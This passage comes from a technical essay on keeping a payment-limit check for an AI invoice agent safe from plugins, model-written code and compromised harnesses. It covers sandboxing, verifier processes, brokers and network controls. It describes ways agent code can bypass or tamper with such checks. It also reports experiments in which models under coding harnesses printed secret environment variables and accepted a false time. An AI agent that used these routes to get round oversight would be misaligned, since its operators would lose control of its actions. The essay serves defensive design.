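0x00001230 OR  0x20000000 = 0x20001230
```

The 5,000 is written to the plugin's own memory. It may corrupt the plugin's data, but the limit is still 500. The masking doesn't detect or report the attempt. It adds two instructions to each write.

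A hostile module might try to jump straight to the store instruction and skip the masking. To guard against this, the rewritten code reserves a processor register for `safe`. Only the masking sequence changes that register, so it always holds an address inside the region, even after such a jump. The rewritten code protects jumps to computed addresses in the same way, with a separate region for code. According to course notes from the University of Washington, the technique reserves five of the 32 registers on the processors of the time.

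Before the module is loaded, a small program can check that every such store uses the reserved register and that only the masking sequence modifies that register. The program checks the finished machine code, so the rewriting tool does not have to be in the trusted computing base.

The original method needed processors whose instructions are all the same length. Instruction lengths vary on x86 processors, so a jump into the middle of an instruction can make the processor interpret the same bytes as different instructions. *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture*, by McCamant and Morrisett, adapted the method to x86. *Lightweight Fault Isolation*, by Yedidia, presented a newer version for ARM64 processors, which are common in phones and increasingly in servers.

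The rewritten code described so far masks writes and jumps but not reads. Tan's 2017 survey, *Principles and Implementation Techniques of Software-Based Fault Isolation*, treats this as a separate variant called integrity-only isolation. It would protect the $500 limit from being changed, but protecting the provider's key from being read requires masking reads too. The module also must not have direct access to system calls, because they could have effects that masking addresses does not prevent.

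A plugin written in Python is harder to confine because the processor executes the interpreter's machine code, and the filter and the plugin share one interpreter, which needs access to both. The company would have to put a second interpreter in the fault domain and run the plugin there.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly, or Wasm, is a portable instruction format that builds in this kind of confinement. A Wasm module stores its data in a linear memory, an array of bytes that it addresses by position, starting from zero. A module can access byte 4,096 of its own array, but it cannot address the harness's `limit`.

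A Wasm runtime inside the harness translates the module into machine code that adds the array's real starting address to each position. In the common design, positions are 32-bit numbers, so they cover only 4 GiB. The runtime reserves that much address space for each module, plus a guard area where any access causes a processor fault. The machine code can then often omit the masking, because a correctly translated access cannot reach memory outside the reserved space and its guard area.

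The module also has no built-in access to files, the network or the clock. It declares the outside functions it needs, known as imports, and the host program supplies them when it starts the module. If the harness supplies only a function that returns an exchange rate, the currency plugin can look up rates, do arithmetic and return a result. If the harness also supplies `send_payment`, the plugin can make payments. The harness controls which outside functions the plugin can call, and a reviewer can read the list of imports without studying the plugin's code.

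Confining the plugin to its own memory and permitted calls doesn't make its answers correct. Suppose a supplier bills 4,000 euros and the filter uses the plugin to convert the sum into dollars before comparing it with the limit. If the plugin returns 40, the payment passes the check and the harness pays 4,000 euros, even though the plugin stayed in its own memory and made only permitted calls. As long as the filter relies on the plugin's answer, the plugin remains in the trusted computing base for the payment rule.

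### When the compiler is wrong

The compiler that translates Wasm into machine code has to get every memory access right. *Full-Stack Correctness in Wasm* (Fallin, 2025) describes a case where Cranelift, the compiler used by the Wasm runtime Wasmtime, failed to do this (CVE-2021-32629). Engineers noticed the flaw in April 2021, when a server process that normally never crashed began to crash.

Positions in linear memory have 32 bits and the machine's registers have 64, so the upper half of the register must be zero before the machine code adds the position to the starting address. Cranelift omitted the instruction to clear the upper half because 32-bit instructions on x86-64 processors clear it automatically. When Cranelift ran short of registers, it also saved some values to the stack and reloaded them later, but it saved only the 32 bits that it treated as meaningful.

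The reload filled the upper half of the register with copies of the value's top bit, which is correct for negative numbers. For position 3 GiB, or 0xC0000000, the top bit is 1, so the register held 0xFFFFFFFFC0000000, which works as minus 1 GiB in the addition. The module then accessed memory 1 GiB before its own array. The flaw could expose addresses up to 2 GiB before the array, where the process might hold other modules' data or, in the company's case, the limit and the key.

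Two years later, another Cranelift error (CVE-2023-26489) let modules reach up to 34 GiB past the end of their memory. Fallin puts the rate of such flaws at about one every two years, even though the developers continually compare Cranelift's results with those of other Wasm implementations on generated test programs. That is a good record for a compiler of roughly 200,000 lines, but any filter that relies on Cranelift has those lines in its trusted computing base.

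An independent checker could remove the compiler from the trusted base again, as the small checking program does in software fault isolation. VeriWasm, presented in 2021, checks that memory accesses in compiled machine code stay within bounds. It supports Lucet, an older runtime, but not Wasmtime. Fallin and academic collaborators have also used automated solvers to check the rules Cranelift uses to choose machine instructions, and this work reproduced the 2023 flaw. A proof covering the sandbox from Wasm to machine code was still in progress when Fallin gave the talk.

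### Memory protection keys

Some processors can divide a process's memory in hardware. On Intel processors with memory protection keys, the kernel labels each page of memory (usually 4 KiB) with one of 16 keys. A register records, for each key, whether the running thread may read or write pages with that label. The harness could put the limit and the provider's key on pages with their own label, allow access to those pages when the filter runs, and block it before the plugin runs.

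The switch is fast because a program can change the register without a system call. *ERIM* (Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2019), a system built on these keys, had an overhead below 1% at 100,000 switches a second, or less than 100 nanoseconds per switch. But the plugin can also use the instruction that changes the register, so ERIM inspects the program's machine code and blocks the execution of pages that contain the instruction outside approved entry points.

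*PKU Pitfalls* (Connor et al., 2020) examined ERIM and a similar system, Hodor, and found that untrusted code could get the kernel to access protected memory on its behalf. The kernel does not distinguish between trusted and untrusted code in the same process, and some of its interfaces did not apply the memory protection keys. Keeping the boundary intact therefore requires controlling the system calls that untrusted code can make, as well as inspecting the code.

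Protection keys have the same problem as address masking when the filter is written in Python. The processor can distinguish pages and register settings, but it can't detect whether the interpreter is running code for the filter or the plugin. Protection keys are better suited to a small native library that holds the provider's key and makes payments itself.

### Speculative execution

A correct compiler can still leave a confidentiality gap. When a processor has to wait for the result of a check, it predicts the outcome and continues. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the abandoned work may have loaded data into the cache, a small, fast memory. A module that can time later memory accesses may be able to infer that data, even though the program's checks would never let it read the data directly.

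OpenJDK lists these attacks among the threats that the Security Manager could not prevent. Browser makers faced the problem on a much larger scale because they ran pages from different websites in one process and relied on the JavaScript engine to keep them apart. After researchers published the Spectre attacks in January 2018, Google began separating websites into different processes for desktop Chrome users, and Mozilla did the same in Firefox in 2021. Both companies accepted the overhead of extra processes despite their extensive experience with in-process sandboxes.

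In the invoice agent, speculative execution endangers the provider's key but not the $500 limit, because it can reveal memory but not change it. To steal the key, an attacker would also need a way to measure time and a way to get the key out of the sandbox. Withholding clocks and network access from the plugin makes the attack harder, though it's difficult to rule out every substitute for a clock. Keeping the key out of the process leaves no key there to steal.

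### Certified purity

*Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (McCann, 2026) uses a Wasm module's import list to decide whether to admit the module. The scheme extends a workflow system that runs on BEAM, the virtual machine for Erlang and Elixir. Each workflow step has an executor that should be pure, meaning that it computes a result and returns directives, which are data structures that describe actions such as a web request. A separate component, the directive interpreter, checks each directive and performs the action. The executor is therefore meant to be in the same position as a model that only emits tool calls.

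McCann's earlier system tried to ensure this by checking which modules an executor's code refers to. That analysis can miss code that constructs a module's name while running, loads native code or starts another program. The new scheme compiles executors to Wasm and lets them import only functions on a whitelist. Some of these functions operate on data, and the others add a directive to the executor's output.

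Before an executor can run, a certifier lists its imports, classifies them against the whitelist, and signs a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the program together with a hash of that classification. When the system loads the executor, a gate checks the signature and both hashes. It then reads the import list from the program file, compares it with the certifier's list, and checks each import against the current whitelist. The gate would therefore reject an executor that imports a file-writing function, even if someone had signed it as pure.

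The gate's own check of the imports protects the filter more than the signature does. A stolen signing key would not put a forbidden import on the whitelist, so McCann's warning that an attacker with the certifier's key could bypass the gate entirely seems too pessimistic given how the paper defines the gate. Even without a gate, a Wasm module cannot call a function that its host has not supplied. The signature is more useful for recording who approved which program.

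McCann proves that an admitted executor can act on the outside world only through the whitelisted functions. The proof does not limit what the executor may request. An executor that returns a directive to pay $4,000 is still pure, so the directive interpreter has to apply the $500 rule. McCann also acknowledges that an executor can run forever unless the runtime imposes limits, and that it can hide confidential data in the address of a web request it asks the interpreter to make. The second problem weakens the paper's claim elsewhere that a pure executor cannot leak data through side channels because it has no input or output of its own.

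The proof depends on five components working correctly: the Wasm runtime, the code behind the whitelisted functions, the whitelist, the gate and the directive interpreter. Only code review currently supports the assumption that the whitelisted functions are harmless. One of McCann's example executors imports a function called `log`, which the whitelist classifies as "pure logging". Under the paper's definition, a pure function communicates nothing to external systems, yet logs are usually meant to be read from outside the program. That may be harmless in practice, but the gate only checks that `log` is on the whitelist and cannot check whether it should be.

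The evaluation covers speed, size and consistency. Checking a production executor took a median of 49 to 53 microseconds (the abstract gives 39 to 42). A complete call to one took 256 to 398 microseconds, which is negligible next to a model call of around 800 milliseconds. Repeated runs with the same input produced identical output. McCann reports no test with an executor written to escape, so the case for security depends on the five components and on the proof, which is on paper and not machine-checked.

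The scheme also leaves some code outside the sandbox. No compiler from BEAM to Wasm exists, so executors written in Elixir still run directly on BEAM, in the same runtime as the gate. McCann's analysis shows that these executors can load native code, which has unrestricted access to the process and could alter the gate or the whitelist. The guarantee for Wasm executors therefore holds only if the company trusts everything that runs beside them. McCann proposes putting the executors and the directive interpreter in separate processes as future hardening.

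### What the inner boundary covers

The other techniques also work only if the company restricts the untrusted code. Suppose the company compiled the filter to Wasm and left the currency plugin as an ordinary import. The filter could no longer reach the harness's memory, but the plugin could still change the filter's linear memory, because that memory is part of the harness's address space and a Wasm sandbox restricts only the code inside it. Memory protection keys can guard the filter's data directly, but only if the company inspects the rest of the program's code and restricts its system calls.

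In case 3, the company can therefore help protect the filter by putting the plugin in a sandbox. The plugin can then only return data and call the functions that the harness supplies, which is nearly the position of the model in case 1. This makes the filter tamper-proof against the plugin to the extent that the runtime, the compiler and the supplied functions are correct. The company would still want to keep the provider's key outside the process, because speculative execution could let the plugin read it.

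The technique is also useful in case 2. `run_python` could start a Python interpreter compiled to Wasm instead of an ordinary child process. If the interpreter had no imports for files or the network, the model's program could not read the file with the provider's key or open a connection to the provider, even though the harness's account is allowed to do both. However, many ordinary Python programs need file or network access, and the company would have to supply each of these abilities individually.

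In case 1, the company needs none of this unless it worries about a flaw in its parser, and it could also put the parser in a sandbox. In case 4, the customer gains nothing from these protections because a dishonest operator chooses the runtime, the whitelist and the functions behind it.

The hardest part of case 3 may be deciding what to put in the sandbox. The company distrusts the currency plugin and can confine it, but has no particular reason to suspect the date-formatting library it imported years ago. A malicious release of that library would load outside the sandbox. To protect the filter against code that nobody thought to confine, the company has to move the filter out of the process.

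## Running the verifier as a separate process

Moving the filter out of the harness takes little programming. The company writes the $500 comparison as a separate program, and the harness starts that program, sends it each proposed payment and reads the result. The filter is now a verifier, and the currency plugin and the date-formatting library can no longer change its limit with an ordinary assignment, because the limit is in another process's memory.

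### What the kernel enforces between two processes

The kernel stores each process's address translations in separate page tables. As long as no entry in the harness's tables maps to the verifier's private memory, no instruction in the harness can access that memory directly. This holds whatever language the plugin is written in, and even if the compiler has a bug like the ones in Cranelift. The company has to trust the kernel and the processor for this, but both were already in the trusted computing base.

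The two processes communicate through the kernel, usually over a pipe, which carries bytes in one direction, or a socket, which carries them in both. The kernel copies the bytes from the sender to the receiver, whose code determines what happens next. The verifier's parser needs the most careful review because a flaw there could let a crafted message take control of the verifier.

Processes can also affect each other through debugging interfaces, shared files and signals, which are short notices that can stop or kill a process. The kernel controls access to these channels mostly by user account, so two processes that share an account can interfere with each other.

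### The precedent of OpenSSH

OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, has relied on process separation for more than twenty years. Its server needs root privileges to create terminals for users and to prove its identity with a private key. It also has to parse data from clients that have not yet logged in. Originally, one process did both, so a bug in the parsing could give an attacker control of the machine.

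In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe dividing the server in two. For each connection, a privileged process called the monitor starts a child to handle the network traffic. The child first changes its file-system root to an empty directory, which hides all other files from it, and switches to an otherwise unused account. The kernel then blocks it from sending signals to other processes or debugging them.

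When the child needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a numbered request over a socket. The monitor looks up the number in a table of requests that are valid at that stage of the login. At first the table permits only two kinds of request. After the encryption keys are exchanged, it permits only a request to look up the user's name. An invalid request makes the monitor shut down. The child can send the monitor a hash to sign and get back the signature, but no request returns the private key.

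Dividing OpenSSH meant changing about 950 of its 44,000 lines and adding roughly 3,000. Afterwards, about two thirds of the code, including libraries, ran without special privileges. Provos and colleagues found that login and file-transfer times barely changed. They also reviewed the security bugs known at the time. One was in zlib, a compression library from another project, so no audit of OpenSSH's own source could have found it. In the divided server, the vulnerable code ran in the unprivileged child, where an attacker who exploited it could not take over the system. The invoice company wants the same protection against a malicious release of its date-formatting library. OpenSSH has since made the separation mandatory.

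In this design, the trusted process starts the untrusted one and performs the sensitive operation itself. A developer can easily lose either feature when copying the design for an agent.

### Why a new process is not enough

OpenSSH gives its child process a new account, whereas coding agents often run their tools in new processes under the user's own account. In their paper on agents as operating systems, Li and colleagues examined what this means for Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0. They ran each harness in fresh containers without internet access and connected all three to the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued fixed tool calls, which showed what the harness would permit regardless of the model's output.

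Each process that a harness started had its own address space, but under all three harnesses, one process could still read the environment variables of another process of the same user. Developers often use these variables, which are named text values that a process receives when it starts, to pass access keys to programs. The researchers asked the model to read a secret stored this way five times under each harness. It printed the secret all five times under Codex CLI and four times under Claude Code. Under Gemini CLI, it read the secret every time but masked it, so the harness had not blocked the access.

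The experiment tested only the reading of environment variables. Li and colleagues also list debugging interfaces as a way for processes under one account to access each other, though how much access these allow depends on the machine's settings. For the invoice agent, the finding means that a program started through `run_python` may be able to read secrets from a verifier running under the same account, even though the two processes have separate page tables.

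#### Accounts

A verifier needs an account that the untrusted code does not share, or a sandbox that has the same effect. An ordinary harness cannot set this up by itself because, as Provos and colleagues point out, Unix offers no portable way for a process without root privileges to switch to another user. If the harness starts the verifier as a child process, the verifier inherits the harness's account.

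The company could instead have the operating system start the verifier under its own account when the machine boots, and have the harness connect to it through a local socket. It could also leave the verifier where it is and run the model's programs under a restricted account, as OpenSSH does with its child process. That would be enough for `run_python` but not for the currency plugin, which runs inside the harness under the harness's account.

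#### Files

The untrusted code must also be unable to write to any file that determines the verifier's answer. These files include the policy file with the $500 limit, the verifier program, its libraries and its interpreter. The code must also be unable to write to the directories that contain them, because a process that can write to a directory can usually replace a file there without permission to edit it.

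Coding agents do not reliably meet this condition for their own settings. Li and colleagues found that all three agents could write to their harness's settings file in the permission mode that bypasses approvals. Gemini CLI's agent could also write to it in a mode meant for accepting edits. The experiment showed that the files were writable, but not that the harness would adopt a changed setting.

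The verifier's answers need the same protection as its rules. Codex CLI can use a second model to review actions, and Li and colleagues tested how this reviewer and a similar monitor in Claude Code respond to failures such as malformed replies and dropped connections. Both failed closed, blocking the action in all five kinds of failure. But Codex CLI stores the reviewer's verdict in a file that the agent can write to, so the agent could still tamper with it.

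Any state the verifier keeps between calls is also part of the policy. To enforce the company's daily limit of $2,000, the verifier has to store the day's total, and a program that could reset that total to zero could exceed the limit without changing it.

#### The launcher

Whatever starts the verifier chooses its program file, arguments and environment variables. Some of those variables tell an interpreter where to look for libraries, so a launcher can change the verifier's behaviour without touching any of its files. The untrusted code must therefore not control the launcher. OpenSSH meets this condition because its privileged process starts first and creates the unprivileged child. If a harness starts its own verifier, the launcher is untrusted code, and the verifier is only as trustworthy as the harness, even if the kernel protects it perfectly once it is running.

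### The External Verifier Contract

If different developers write the harness and the verifier, they need to agree on a format for the messages between the two programs. *An External Verifier Contract for Agent Authorization Decisions* (Kondoju, 2026) proposes one. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that one person submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft, dated 27 August, is not a standard and is due to expire in February 2027.

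Kondoju founded Bolyra, which publishes a verifier for the contract. In July, he disclosed a pending patent application that might cover parts of the first version (Kondoju, 2026, *Viswanadha Pratap Kondoju's Statement about IPR related to draft-kondoju-evc*). He does not believe implementers need any of its claims, and he intends to license any necessary ones free of charge.

The draft calls the program that is about to act the "host", which in an agent is the harness. For each decision, the host starts a new verifier process, writes one JSON request to its standard input and closes that input. The verifier writes one JSON verdict to its standard output and exits. The host then reads the verdict and enforces it.

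#### The request

Suppose the invoice agent's model now asks to pay $400, which is within the limit. The harness could send this request:

```
{
  "version": 1,
  "bundle": "(proof of the agent's authority)",
  "request": {
    "agent_name": "invoice-agent",
    "project_key": "/srv/invoices",
    "program": "invoice-harness",
    "model": "example-model",
    "granted_capabilities": ["send_payment"],
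    "tool_call": {
      "name": "send_payment",
      "arguments": {"to": "Acme Ltd", "amount": 400}
    }
  },
  "now_unix": 1791374400
}
```

The bundle is evidence that the agent has the authority it claims, such as a signed permission from the company. The host passes it on without inspecting or changing it, so the same host can work with verifiers that use different kinds of proof. The last field gives the current time in seconds since the start of 1970. The verifier must use this value, rather than its own clock, to decide whether a permission has expired.

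The harness should therefore take the time from the operating system and never from the conversation. Li and colleagues gave the three coding agents a tool that returned a false time, and the agents accepted it in all 15 runs.

This example adds the `tool_call` field. The contract requires a list of capabilities, which are names for what the host intends to permit, but has no required field for a tool's arguments. Without the added field, the verifier would receive the agent's request to make a payment but not the amount. The harness could use two capability names, one for payments up to $500 and one for larger payments, but then the harness would be comparing the amount with the limit, and the company moved the verifier out of the harness to protect that comparison.

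The draft's schema allows extra fields, so the request above is valid. But a verifier that does not support the amount field may ignore it and approve a $4,000 payment because the agent has the `send_payment` capability. The company has to write or configure a verifier that reads the amount and refuses requests without one. The proof in the bundle may not cover the amount either. In the reference verifier that Kondoju describes, the signature covers the agent's name, the project, the program, the model, the capabilities and an expiry time, so the harness is the only source for the $400.

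#### The verdict

The company's verifier checks the proof, compares 400 with 500, and prints:

```
{"verdict": "allow", "kind": "classical"}
```

The `kind` field indicates that the verifier uses ordinary signatures and policy checks rather than zero-knowledge proofs, which can establish a fact about a credential without revealing the credential. The field is informational, and a host must not relax any check because of it.

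For the $4,000 invoice, the verdict would be a denial with a code and a short explanation. The contract has a closed list of 15 codes, and none is specifically for an excessive amount, so the company would have to use a similar one, such as `scope_exceeded`. If the verifier returned an unlisted code, such as `amount_exceeded`, the host would still refuse the payment, but it would have to record the refusal as the result of an invalid verdict.

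On the harness's side, most of the contract fits into one function:

```
def allowed(request):
    try:
        p = subprocess.run(VERIFIER, input=json.dumps(request).encode(),
                           capture_output=True, timeout=10)
        if p.returncode != 0:              # error or death by signal
            return False
        verdict = json.loads(p.stdout)     # exactly one JSON value
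        check_schema(verdict)              # raises an error if invalid
        return verdict["verdict"] == "allow" and reserve_nonces(verdict)
    except Exception:
        return False                       # fail closed
```

The verifier's exit status takes precedence over its printed verdict. A process returns this number when it ends, and by convention zero means success. If the verifier prints "allow" but exits with any other number, the host must refuse the tool call, because the verifier may have failed while saving something its answer depended on.

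The host also has to enforce the time limit, because a hung verifier may not stop itself. The draft recommends ten seconds, after which the host kills the process and refuses the action. Killing the right process takes some care. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Code's tool for stopping a task reported success while the target process kept running.

Unreadable output also leads to a refusal. This includes an empty answer, text before or after the JSON object, two objects in a row, and fields that the schema doesn't allow. The host must also limit how much output it accepts, but the function above omits that limit for brevity.

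Verifiers can break the rule against surrounding text by accident, because libraries sometimes print warnings or progress bars to standard output. Kondoju's reference design therefore runs the checks in a second process inside the verifier, called the worker, and the verifier captures anything the worker's libraries print. The worker sends the verdict over a private channel to its parent, and only the parent writes to the output that the host reads.

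#### Nonces

A valid proof could be used twice, for instance if the harness sends the same request again after a lost connection. To prevent this, a proof can contain a nonce, a value that is valid only once. In the contract's default mode, the verifier keeps the record of used nonces. A company with several hosts can instead keep the record in a shared database, and the verifier then returns the nonces with its verdict:

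```
{
  "verdict": "allow",
  "kind": "classical",
  "consume_nonces": [
    {"issuer_key": "company-key-1", "nonce": "7315",
     "retain_until": 1791460800}
  ]
}
```

Before paying on this "allow", the host must insert every nonce into durable storage with an operation that fails if the nonce is already there. If any insertion fails, the host refuses the payment as a repeat.

The harness records the nonce before paying because, if it paid first and crashed before recording the nonce, it could make the same payment again after a restart. A crash after the nonce is recorded but before payment leaves the supplier unpaid until the agent obtains a new proof, which is inconvenient but loses no money. If two copies of the harness present the same proof at the same moment, only one can insert the nonce, so only one can pay.

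The nonce limits how often the agent can use a proof, but it doesn't limit the amount unless the proof also covers it. The signature in the reference design doesn't cover the amount.

### Testing the host with bad verifiers

Most of the contract's safety rules apply to the host, and Kondoju provides a test suite for them. The suite replaces the real verifier with small programs, most of which break the contract in one specific way. One prints a valid "allow" and then exits with an error. Others add stray bytes after the verdict, send a valid "allow" after the deadline, or flood the output. The current version has 28 tests, which use 27 of these programs.

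A host that refused everything would pass most of these tests, so the suite also includes well-behaved verifiers whose permission the host must respect. The host has to report why it refused, which shows whether it detected the actual fault or refused for an unrelated reason. When a verifier hangs, the suite checks that the host killed the process.

Two reference hosts, one in JavaScript and one in Rust, pass all the tests. A maintainer of mcp-use, a separate agent framework, wrote a third host from the contract's text alone, and it passed all 27 tests of an earlier version. This work also revealed two easily missed rules in the draft, which Kondoju clarified in the August revision. These results are reasonable evidence that developers can implement the contract correctly, although only one of the three hosts comes from outside the project.

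Kondoju acknowledges that the suite cannot fully test whether a host records a nonce before acting, as it should. Within a single approval, a host that acts first looks the same from outside as one that records first, unless a tester can interrupt it between the two steps.

The suite also doesn't test how the harness builds requests or carries out payments, which matters most for the $500 rule. The test program supplies a finished request that the host only forwards, and the "action" is a line the host writes to a log file. A harness could therefore pass every test and still put the wrong amount in its requests, or have a second payment tool that never calls the verifier. The company would need its own tests for both.

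### What the host still controls

The contract protects an honest host from a faulty verifier and a forged proof. As Kondoju writes, "a host that trusts a misbehaving verifier is the actual vulnerability". The contract does not cover a dishonest or compromised host, because it relies on the host at nearly every step.

| Task of the host | If the host is compromised | Effect on the invoice company |
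|---|---|---|
| Start the verifier | It starts another program, or none | Nothing applies the $500 rule |
| Describe the action | It describes a different payment | The verifier approves $400 and the harness pays $4,000 |
| Supply the time | It supplies an earlier time | An expired permission still works |
| Record nonces, in the shared-database mode | It skips the record | One proof covers several payments |
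| Carry out the verdict | It ignores a denial | The harness pays anyway |

In every row, the verifier can correctly answer each request it receives, with its limit, code and keys intact. The process boundary isolates the verifier's decision, but the harness still enforces that decision and holds the provider's key.

The process boundary therefore makes the trusted computing base smaller for some claims but not others. For the claim "the verifier denies every request above $500", the base excludes the harness and its libraries if the verifier has its own account, protected files and an independent launcher. For the claim "the harness refuses every `send_payment` call above $500", the base still includes the harness and its libraries, because the harness has to query the verifier and enforce its decision. The verifier's code is then added to the base.

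In case 1, where the model only emits tool calls, the harness can be trusted and the separate verifier works as intended. A correct in-process filter would already have stopped the $4,000 payment, so the benefits of separating the verifier are mainly organisational. For example, the finance department could own the limit while another team maintains the harness, and several agents could share one verifier.

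Separation helps most in case 2, where model-written code runs in a child process. If the model's programs run under an account that cannot read the provider's key or write to the verifier's files, they cannot change the rule or use the key to make payments that bypass it. Most of this protection comes from the accounts and file permissions, so a verifier that shares its account with those programs adds little.

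In case 3, the currency plugin runs inside the harness and can do everything in the table. Because the separate verifier runs under its own account, the plugin cannot raise the limit for any other agents in the company that rely on it. The plugin can still spend the company's money through the harness it is in.

The operator in case 4 controls both processes and can replace either. Running the verifier on someone else's machine would prevent the operator from changing its rules, and Bolyra offers a preview of such a hosted service. But the operator would still control which requests the harness sends, and the service would have no record of a payment that the harness never sent to it.

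In OpenSSH, by contrast, the monitor holds the private key and makes the signature itself, so a compromised child that skips the request gets no signature. To get the same protection for payments, the invoice company would have to move the payment provider's key from the harness to a process that checks each payment before making it.

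## Putting the verifier on the only path to the tool

A verifier can stop a payment without the harness's help only if the payment cannot succeed without going through the verifier. The company can ensure this by giving the verifier the only copy of the provider's key, so that the provider rejects requests from anyone else. It can also give the verifier the only network route out of the agent's environment, so that other requests never reach the provider. Security engineers call this complete mediation, which is Anderson's requirement that the check run every time. Meeting that requirement no longer depends on the harness calling the verifier.

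### A broker for payments

A broker is a process that holds a credential and uses it on behalf of other programs. In the reworked invoice agent, the broker runs under its own account, with protected files and an independent launcher. The `send_payment` function in the harness only passes a supplier's name, an invoice number and an amount to the broker through a local socket. The core of the broker looks like this:

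```
def handle(msg):                                  # runs in the broker
    try:
        amount = whole_cents(msg["amount"])       # parsed once
        account = suppliers[msg["supplier"]]      # the company's own records
        ref = (msg["supplier"], msg["invoice"])
        if not (0 < amount <= 50_000):            # $500
            return "refused"
        reserve(ref, amount)                      # once per invoice, $2,000 a day
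    except Exception:
        return "refused"                          # fail closed
    return provider.pay(KEY, account, amount, reference=ref)
```

The `reserve` function records the invoice and the day's new total in one database transaction. The transaction fails if the invoice is already recorded or the new total would exceed $2,000. Both checks hold even when two requests arrive at once.

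When the harness requests a $4,000 payment, the broker rejects it. Even a compromised harness can't then make the payment, because it doesn't have the key. Understating the amount as $400 doesn't help either, because the broker makes the payment and sends only the amount requested.

The broker reduces but does not eliminate the damage in cases 2 and 3. The currency plugin can still send the broker a message, and so can a program started through `run_python` if it can reach the socket. Either could use invented invoice numbers to pay up to $2,000 a day to suppliers in the company's records, but could not pay an unknown account or exceed the limits.

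The company should also have the provider cancel the old key and issue a new one to the broker, because the harness used to hold the old key and a copy may survive in a backup or a log. If the $4,000 invoice is genuine, an employee can pay it with a separate login. The broker's guarantee covers only payments by the agent, so it does not apply to payments made with that login.

### Certificates and short-lived credentials

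*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that change cloud infrastructure. Suppose an agent proposes to open port 443 on a firewall. A separate admission service assesses the proposal and, if it approves, signs a certificate listing the operation, target and parameters. The agent presents this certificate to the broker, which alone has the authority to make the change.

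He and Yu criticise designs that stop at the certificate. If the agent has its own cloud credentials, it can skip the admission service, and the certificate is then only a record for auditors. Their broker acts only if eight conditions hold together:

execute ⟺ signature ∧ match ∧ time ∧ policy ∧ revocation ∧ drift ∧ replay ∧ scope

The signature must be valid, the request must match the certificate, and the certificate must not have expired. The certificate must also carry the current policy version and the current revocation number, a counter that administrators raise to cancel all outstanding certificates. The drift condition requires the target to be in nearly the same state as it was at approval, and the replay condition requires a nonce that has not been used before.

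The scope condition requires that each restriction in the certificate can be enforced by something on the path. For example, Amazon's cloud can limit a credential to one kind of change on one firewall but may not be able to limit it to port 443. In that case, the broker's proxy compares the port in the request with the port in the certificate. If nothing can enforce a restriction, the broker refuses.

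If all eight conditions hold, the broker obtains a temporary credential for that one change. Credentials last 60 seconds on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, and 900 seconds on Amazon's cloud, the minimum there.

He and Yu tested nine kinds of faulty request or system failure, with 1,000 cases of each, and the broker blocked every one. They simulated some of the failures, such as losing contact with the revocation service. In all nine scenarios, the request reached the broker or its proxy, so the tests support the broker's logic but provide little evidence about an agent that contacts the cloud directly. He and Yu assume that the cloud rejects such an agent because no agent has standing credentials and the cloud accepts changes only from the broker.

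The broker added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change and 136.9 milliseconds to a firewall change on Amazon's cloud. The text and tables give different times for issuing the credential for the firewall change (105.2 and 46.7 milliseconds), but only the lower number fits the total. The delay hardly matters for firewall changes or payments. Availability is a bigger problem, because no agent can change anything while the broker is down.

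### Closing the network route

A broker controls only actions that need its credential. A program started through `run_python` can post the company's customer list on a public website without any credential. To prevent that, the company has to control the agent's network route.

NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes a sandbox that controls both the route and the credentials. The agent runs inside the sandbox, and a trusted program called the supervisor runs a proxy outside it. With the container tools Docker and Podman, the agent's container has no network connection, only a private socket to the supervisor, so a program that ignores its proxy settings still cannot connect directly.

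The proxy denies every connection that the policy does not list. NVIDIA's *About Gateways and Sandboxes* explains that the policy pairs each destination with the programs that may contact it. The company could let its payment program reach the provider and deny the same connection to the Python interpreter that runs the model's code. OpenShell also stores a hash of each authorised program the first time it observes the program, and denies the connection if the file later changes.

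Two Linux features protect this arrangement from interference from inside. Landlock restricts which files a process can open, and OpenShell uses it to hide the supervisor's private socket from the agent. Seccomp filters system calls. OpenShell uses it to block calls that let one process debug another, along with calls that programs have used to escape from containers.

The agent receives a placeholder instead of the payment provider's key. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key only in requests to approved hosts, ports and paths. A program that reads its environment variables would find only the placeholder.

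These controls do not yet enforce the $500 rule. OpenShell's rules for ordinary web requests cover the method and path, which would typically be the same for payments of $400 and $4,000, with the amount in the body. NVIDIA's *Supervisor Middleware* describes processing stages that run after the policy admits a request and before OpenShell inserts the credential. A stage can deny a request, so the company could compare the amount with its limit there, and the supervisor would then act as the payment broker.

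The company would also have to change two defaults. If a destination has no `protocol` setting, OpenShell allows requests to it with any method and path. Request rules run in `audit` mode by default, which logs violations but still forwards the requests. NVIDIA recommends testing the rules in this mode, then switching to `enforce` to block violations.

### Paths around the check

A sandbox may cover only some of an agent's tools. For example, a coding agent might run shell commands in a sandbox but edit files with a built-in file tool that runs in the harness. A write that the sandbox blocks in the shell can then succeed through the file tool, unless the harness applies the same rules. Li and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction, from the file tool to the shell.

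The remedy is to put the whole agent, including the harness, inside the boundary. OpenShell does this, and so does *Kairos*, which runs an unmodified agent in a small virtual machine. Products differ in which tools their sandboxes cover, and an update can change that coverage, so the company has to check it for each version it deploys.

A verifier can also run outside the harness without being on the path. Microsoft offers a sidecar for its Agent Governance Toolkit, a policy service that runs beside the agent. According to its guide to combining the toolkit with OpenShell, the sidecar "does not yet transparently intercept tool calls". Some code in the harness therefore has to send each call to the sidecar, and a plugin in the harness can skip that step. In the guide's example, a request to create a GitHub issue has to pass both the toolkit's policy and OpenShell's. If the plugin skipped the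 toolkit, OpenShell would still apply its network rules, but not the toolkit's rules about who may do what.

The network can leave gaps too. On Kubernetes, OpenShell relies on network rules that some clusters accept but do not enforce. The company can test for this by trying to contact the provider directly from a small program in the agent's environment, using a valid test key. If the provider answers, the agent can bypass the broker.

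### Tamper resistance and visibility

People often move a check out of the harness to make it "stronger", which can refer to its tamper resistance (who can change or bypass it) or its visibility (what information it can use). The original filter had excellent visibility, with access to the exact amount and the whole conversation, but any plugin could disable it. Landlock is hard to tamper with because the kernel enforces it, but it can only distinguish one file from another and has no access to invoice details.

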